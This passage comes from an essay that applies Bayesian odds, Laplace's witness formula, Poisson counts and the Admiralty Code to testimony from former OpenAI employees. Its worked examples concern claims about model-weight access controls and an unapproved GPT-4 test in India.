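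Log access is the best way to learn what happened in an AI incident, because a model leaves a detailed record and the people who ran it may not know what it did. Its value depends heavily on how much the company opens. METR and Redwood could have missed the German website because it fell outside their brief. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors in November 2026 should make access more regular. But the agreements are voluntary and can end when findings embarrass the company, and the dispute over the researchers fired in October was partly about how OpenAI's staff should deal with METR.

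OpenAI could not end an audit that the law required. Its existing arrangements don't go that far. Its security certificates are voluntary, and it assesses its own governance framework each year. Tom's Hardware describes the accord that OpenAI and five other companies signed with the White House in September 2026 as a promise to "self-police". An auditor would be well placed to judge whether OpenAI's controls on model weights work today, but would have no particular reason to find out whether they worked in 2023.

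Lawsuits reveal more about a company's past than about its current practice. In Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed his memo and Murati testified under oath about Altman. OpenAI would not have volunteered either account. The lawyers had little reason to ask for test schedules or permission records, because the case was about the nonprofit. A lawsuit over a dismissal could reveal more about why someone was fired, and a shareholder suit over false statements about safety might produce evidence about the tests themselves.

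Regulators can ask for the same documents without waiting for a dispute. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from the developers of the most capable models and evaluate those models itself. California receives reports of serious incidents. Either could learn things about OpenAI that no former employee is free to publish, but because of secrecy, outsiders might see only a fine or hear nothing.

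Checking Saunders's claim about access controls would require permission lists and incident tickets from before February 2024, and settling the argument over GPT-4o would require timestamps from May of that year. OpenAI may have deleted some of these records in the ordinary course of business. A court or regulator that wants them has to order the company to preserve them while they still exist. A reviewer who arrives after the next incident will probably look only at records from the most recent weeks.

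## Turning testimony into a probability

A reader who has to form a view without OpenAI's records can still combine the testimony consistently, using a rule from probability theory called Bayes' theorem:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 80% equals odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

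### Agreement, repetition and denial

The numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a claim is true, and a witness then makes a statement that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The table gives four things that might happen next.

| What the reader learns next | Ratio | New odds | New probability |
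|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good witness, with no link to the first, says the same | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Someone repeats what the first witness said | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| A colleague who has discussed the matter with the first witness agrees | 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| The company issues a routine denial | 0.84 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on the same problem two centuries ago. He took an event that was as likely as not beforehand, with *m* witnesses who confirmed it, *n* who denied it, and a probability *p* that each told the truth. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) gives his result:

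*P = p^(m−n) / (p^(m−n) + (1−p)^(m−n))*

A witness who is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, so the formula gives 80% for one witness and 94% for two. Only the difference between *m* and *n* matters, so five witnesses against three count the same as two against none, as long as all of them are equally truthful and none has influenced another.

Former OpenAI staff rarely meet the condition about influence. Nolan (2025) repeated Kokotajlo's estimate, made five months earlier, that nearly half of the long-term-risk staff had left. The repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence. Saunders wrote that "I and other employees who resigned" doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time, but the senators heard only from him, so his mention of the others also has a ratio of 1.

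Partial dependence is harder to judge. The New Yorker and the book excerpt behind *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* may share sources for Altman's silence about the India test, so a ratio near 1.5 seems fair for whichever account someone reads second.

To set that ratio, a reader has to ask how likely the later witness was to say this given what the earlier one had said. Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, describes doing this with Joseph Kadane for seven witnesses from the Sacco and Vanzetti murder trial. The weight they gave one witness, Wade, depended partly on how far they believed another, Pelser. Some of the accounts they wanted to test were too complicated to work out the ratios by hand, so they used software. The alternative is to treat linked statements as one item and ask how probable the whole set is under each hypothesis. *Relative plausibility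 versus probabilism* (2026) recommends this as a way to avoid double counting.

The figure for the denial is 0.84 (80/95), which assumes that companies deny 80% of true accusations and 95% of false ones. A routine denial is weak evidence because a company would probably issue one whether or not the accusation was true.

### Unlikely claims and partly reliable witnesses

David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony could establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous still. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio has to exceed the odds against the event. If a reader gives a claim one chance in 1,000, testimony with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the probability only to about 0.4%.

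Poisson (2019), in *English Translation of Poisson's "Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements"*, a nineteenth-century work on court verdicts, added that an event remains improbable even after an honest witness reports it if the witness's chance of error is much larger than the event's prior probability.

Hume's argument does little damage to the main claims about OpenAI, because loose permissions and hurried launches are nowhere near miraculous.

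Several independent witnesses can also be more convincing when their story is implausible than when it is plausible. *Testimony* (2003), by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, examines this "too odd not to be true" reasoning. Their *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* finds that when independent sources are each only partly reliable, reports that fit together deserve more confidence.

Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers, and each of two witnesses knows the answer 30% of the time and otherwise guesses. If they give the same answer, it has about a 76% chance of being right. With 100 possible answers, each answer starts out ten times less likely, but an answer they agree on has about a 95% chance of being right, because guesses would rarely match.

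Tucker's *From Unreliable Sources*, a critique of how intelligence services assess informants, gives an extreme case. Two people who have never been in contact each guess a seven-digit code, and neither believes their own guess. The chance that they produce the same number by coincidence is one in ten million. If the numbers matched, an analyst would still have to rule out a common source, such as a taxi company's telephone number that both had seen.

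Two unhappy engineers could each complain that OpenAI's "security was not prioritized" without either having seen a flaw. If two engineers independently described the same way of copying model weights, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. But independence is hard to establish, because colleagues at OpenAI shared a Slack workspace and sometimes a team, so both accounts could come from the same source.

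Witnesses also become more credible when they agree. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) gives an example in which a witness reports the colour of a ball drawn from a box. The probability that this witness is telling the truth rises from 85% to 95% when a second witness reports the same colour. If a third witness then names a different colour, the probability falls to 83% for the first two and is 76% for the third, though all three are equally prone to lie.

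Tucker considers it a fallacy to trust sources more because they agree, since an adversary can plant several liars who confirm each other. His objection is strong against a group of former colleagues who vouch for one another, but much weaker when the accused company confirms their claims.

### The arithmetic of silence

The same rule measures how much the exit agreements weaken the argument that few former OpenAI employees have complained.

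Suppose 300 people have left, and that 2% of leavers would publicly criticise the company's safety practice if it was adequate and 6% if it was inadequate. We would then expect 6 critics in the first case and 18 in the second. Suppose 6 appear.

The Poisson distribution, which first appeared in the same book on verdicts, gives the probability of each possible count when many people each have a small chance of acting. If the expected number is *λ*, the probability of seeing exactly *k* is *λ^k e^(−λ) / k!*. The probability of seeing six critics is about 16% if the reader expected 6, and about 0.07% if the reader expected 18. Seeing six therefore favours "adequate" by about 220 to 1.

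If exit agreements silence two thirds of the leavers, the expected number of critics falls to 2 if practice was adequate and 6 if it was not. The probability of seeing six critics is then about 1.2% in the first case and 16% in the second, so the same six people are now evidence for "inadequate", by about 13 to 1. The count favours neither conclusion when the agreements silence about 45% of leavers, and a reader who does not know whether the true share is above or below that cannot tell which conclusion the count supports.

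Jacob Hilton's case shows how a contract could distort such a count. In a post on 24 May 2024, reproduced by Fortune (2024), he wrote that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement about a year earlier "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". During that year, an outsider would have counted him as a contented former employee. Eleven days after the post, he signed the right-to-warn letter.

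Both ratios are too extreme because the formula assumes that each person decides alone, when former employees influence one another. Roose reported that the exits of Sutskever and Leike "galvanized" other former employees to speak. If critics always came forward in groups of three, six critics would count as only two independent decisions, and the ratios would shrink from 220 to about 6 and from 13 to about 2.4. They would still point in opposite directions, but neither would be close to settling the question.

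Roose also noted that some of the group had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has become concerned with existential threats from AI. A shared worldview is another reason people might speak out together, regardless of what they saw at work. Kokotajlo told Roose that he put the chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Someone who believes that would probably call almost any AI company reckless, so his calling OpenAI reckless has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

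### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services face the same task with informants, and many of them use the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed around the time of the Second World War. An analyst grades the source with a letter, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if there is no basis for judging. The analyst separately grades the information with a number, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if its truth cannot be judged.

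When Saunders testified to the Senate, he would probably have rated an F for reliability, because nobody had checked an earlier report of his. His claim about access controls would perhaps have rated a 3 for credibility, "possibly true". Kokotajlo would also have started as an F. His claim about India became a 1 when Microsoft confirmed it.

The code helps a reader of testimony by separating whether to trust the person from whether the claim is likely. People often consider only one of these. Tucker blames some intelligence failures on analysts who believed trusted sources' implausible claims, such as those about Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories. Before the 1973 war, he writes, Israeli intelligence made the opposite mistake and ignored informants who warned that Egypt planned to attack.

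The code's letter corresponds roughly to the likelihood of the testimony and its number to the prior probability of the claim. Tucker's main criticism is that nobody multiplies the two, so a B3 and a C2 cannot be ranked. He reports that most sources receive a B2, which sounds favourable without sounding overconfident. The code also handles hearsay badly. Tucker would multiply the reliability of each link in the chain, so a claim that a 90% reliable person passes on from a 50% reliable one would be rated 45%.

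### The objection to invented numbers

All of this arithmetic depends on guesses. Nobody has measured how often companies deny true accusations, or what share of departing employees would criticise a careless laboratory. Multiplying guesses can produce a figure such as 84%, which looks like a measurement. Someone who dislikes OpenAI can also get the answer they want by adjusting each guess slightly, because the small adjustments multiply.

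A witness's past accuracy will not supply the missing numbers. Tucker explains that most sources have made too few checkable claims for a meaningful success rate, and that an informant with a long record of small truths may be preparing one large lie. Rates from research on corporate whistleblowers can also mislead. If about 30% of whistleblower suits under one American law ended in a settlement, that figure already reflects the fact that someone made an accusation. A reader who starts from it and then multiplies by the witness's likelihood ratio counts the accusation twice.

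Tucker replies that a subjective probability isn't arbitrary, because a person can give reasons for it and others can challenge them. That is true, but it justifies a range better than a single number. One way to use a range is to average over it. A model in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) does this for a witness's error rate, which it treats as unknown but between zero and 20%.

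A simpler way is to do the calculation with low, middle and high guesses for each input and see which input changes the answer most. The final figure may be of little use, but a reader then knows which fact to look for. Readers who refuse to use numbers still make these guesses, usually without noticing, and nobody can check them.

### The India test, before and after Microsoft's retraction

The claim here is that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without first getting the Deployment Safety Board's approval. The inputs are again guesses.

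| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before Kokotajlo spoke | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Ratio for his hearsay | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Ratio for Microsoft's first denial | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Probability on the day of publication** | **8%** | **33%** | **80%** |
| Ratio for the denial and retraction together | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Probability after the retraction** | **97%** | **99%** | **Over 99%** |

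The starting probability must be for the specific claim that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval. Microsoft's 2023 statement to Semafor about chatbot tests in India makes such a trial more plausible, but its reference to "earlier models" is evidence against the model being GPT-4. The likelihood ratio for Kokotajlo's testimony is fairly high for hearsay because he named details that Microsoft could check. He was ready to forfeit equity he valued at about $1.7 million, most of his net worth, which supports his sincerity but not his colleagues' accuracy.

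The denial has a much lower ratio than a routine denial because it was specific. In the middle column, it lowers the probability of the claim from 56% to 33%.

The retraction replaces the denial, so the calculation treats the two as one event. Multiplying by 0.4 as well would count a withdrawn denial as evidence against the claim. Companies must very rarely issue false confessions of this kind, and a ratio of 100 is probably too cautious. Even so, it shrinks the range from 72 percentage points to about 3, so the starting guess hardly matters any more. A reader who has seen only the NZ Herald copy of the article, without the retraction, would still put the probability at 33%.

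The retraction does not confirm Kokotajlo's further claim that the board learned of the test and did nothing to stop a wider release, although his accuracy on the confirmed points raises the likelihood ratio for his testimony a little. A starting probability of 30% to 50% and a ratio of 2 to 5 give a probability of 46% to 83% that the claim is true.

### The access controls

The version of Saunders's claim worth testing is a modest one, that at some point before February 2024, flaws gave many more OpenAI employees than the company intended a way to copy the weights of a leading model. With every input at its middle value, the probability is 84%. The last column shows how much the probability changes when one input goes from its lowest to its highest value and the others stay at their middle values.

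| Input | Low | Middle | High | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 33% | 50% | 72% to 91% |
| Saunders's sworn, first-hand statement | 3 | 6 | 10 | 72% to 90% |
| The unnamed researcher in the Gladstone report | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 77% to 93% |
| Aschenbrenner's memo | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 81% to 87% |
| OpenAI's reply that such claims "appear outdated" | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 82% to 84% |

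The probability would be 39% if every input took its lowest value and 98% if every input took its highest. Neither case is likely, so roughly 70% to 93% is a reasonable range.

The full claim, with its "hundreds" of employees and "long periods", is less probable than the modest one, because each added detail could be wrong. Suppose that, if the flaws existed, there is a 70% chance that they were open to hundreds of people and a separate 70% chance that they lasted for a long time. Multiplying these by the probability that the flaws existed gives about 41% for the full claim. That is probably a little low, because a flaw that many people could use may also be one that the company was slow to fix. Still, the lower probability of the full claim is a good reason to quote Saunders with more confidence on the existence of the flaws than on their extent.

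The memo and OpenAI's reply barely change the final probability, although much of the public argument has been about them. More reporting on why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner would change it by a few percentage points at most. The starting probability has a large effect, but improving it would take evidence on how AI companies of that period controlled access to their models, and hardly anyone outside those companies has that evidence.

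The researcher in the Gladstone report matters about as much, and the uncertainty about him would be much easier to resolve. His ratio is 1 if he is Saunders and could be 4 if he is a different engineer. If Harris and Harris said he was Saunders, the middle estimate would fall from 84% to 77%. If they said he was someone else who had reached his account independently, it would rise to 93%.
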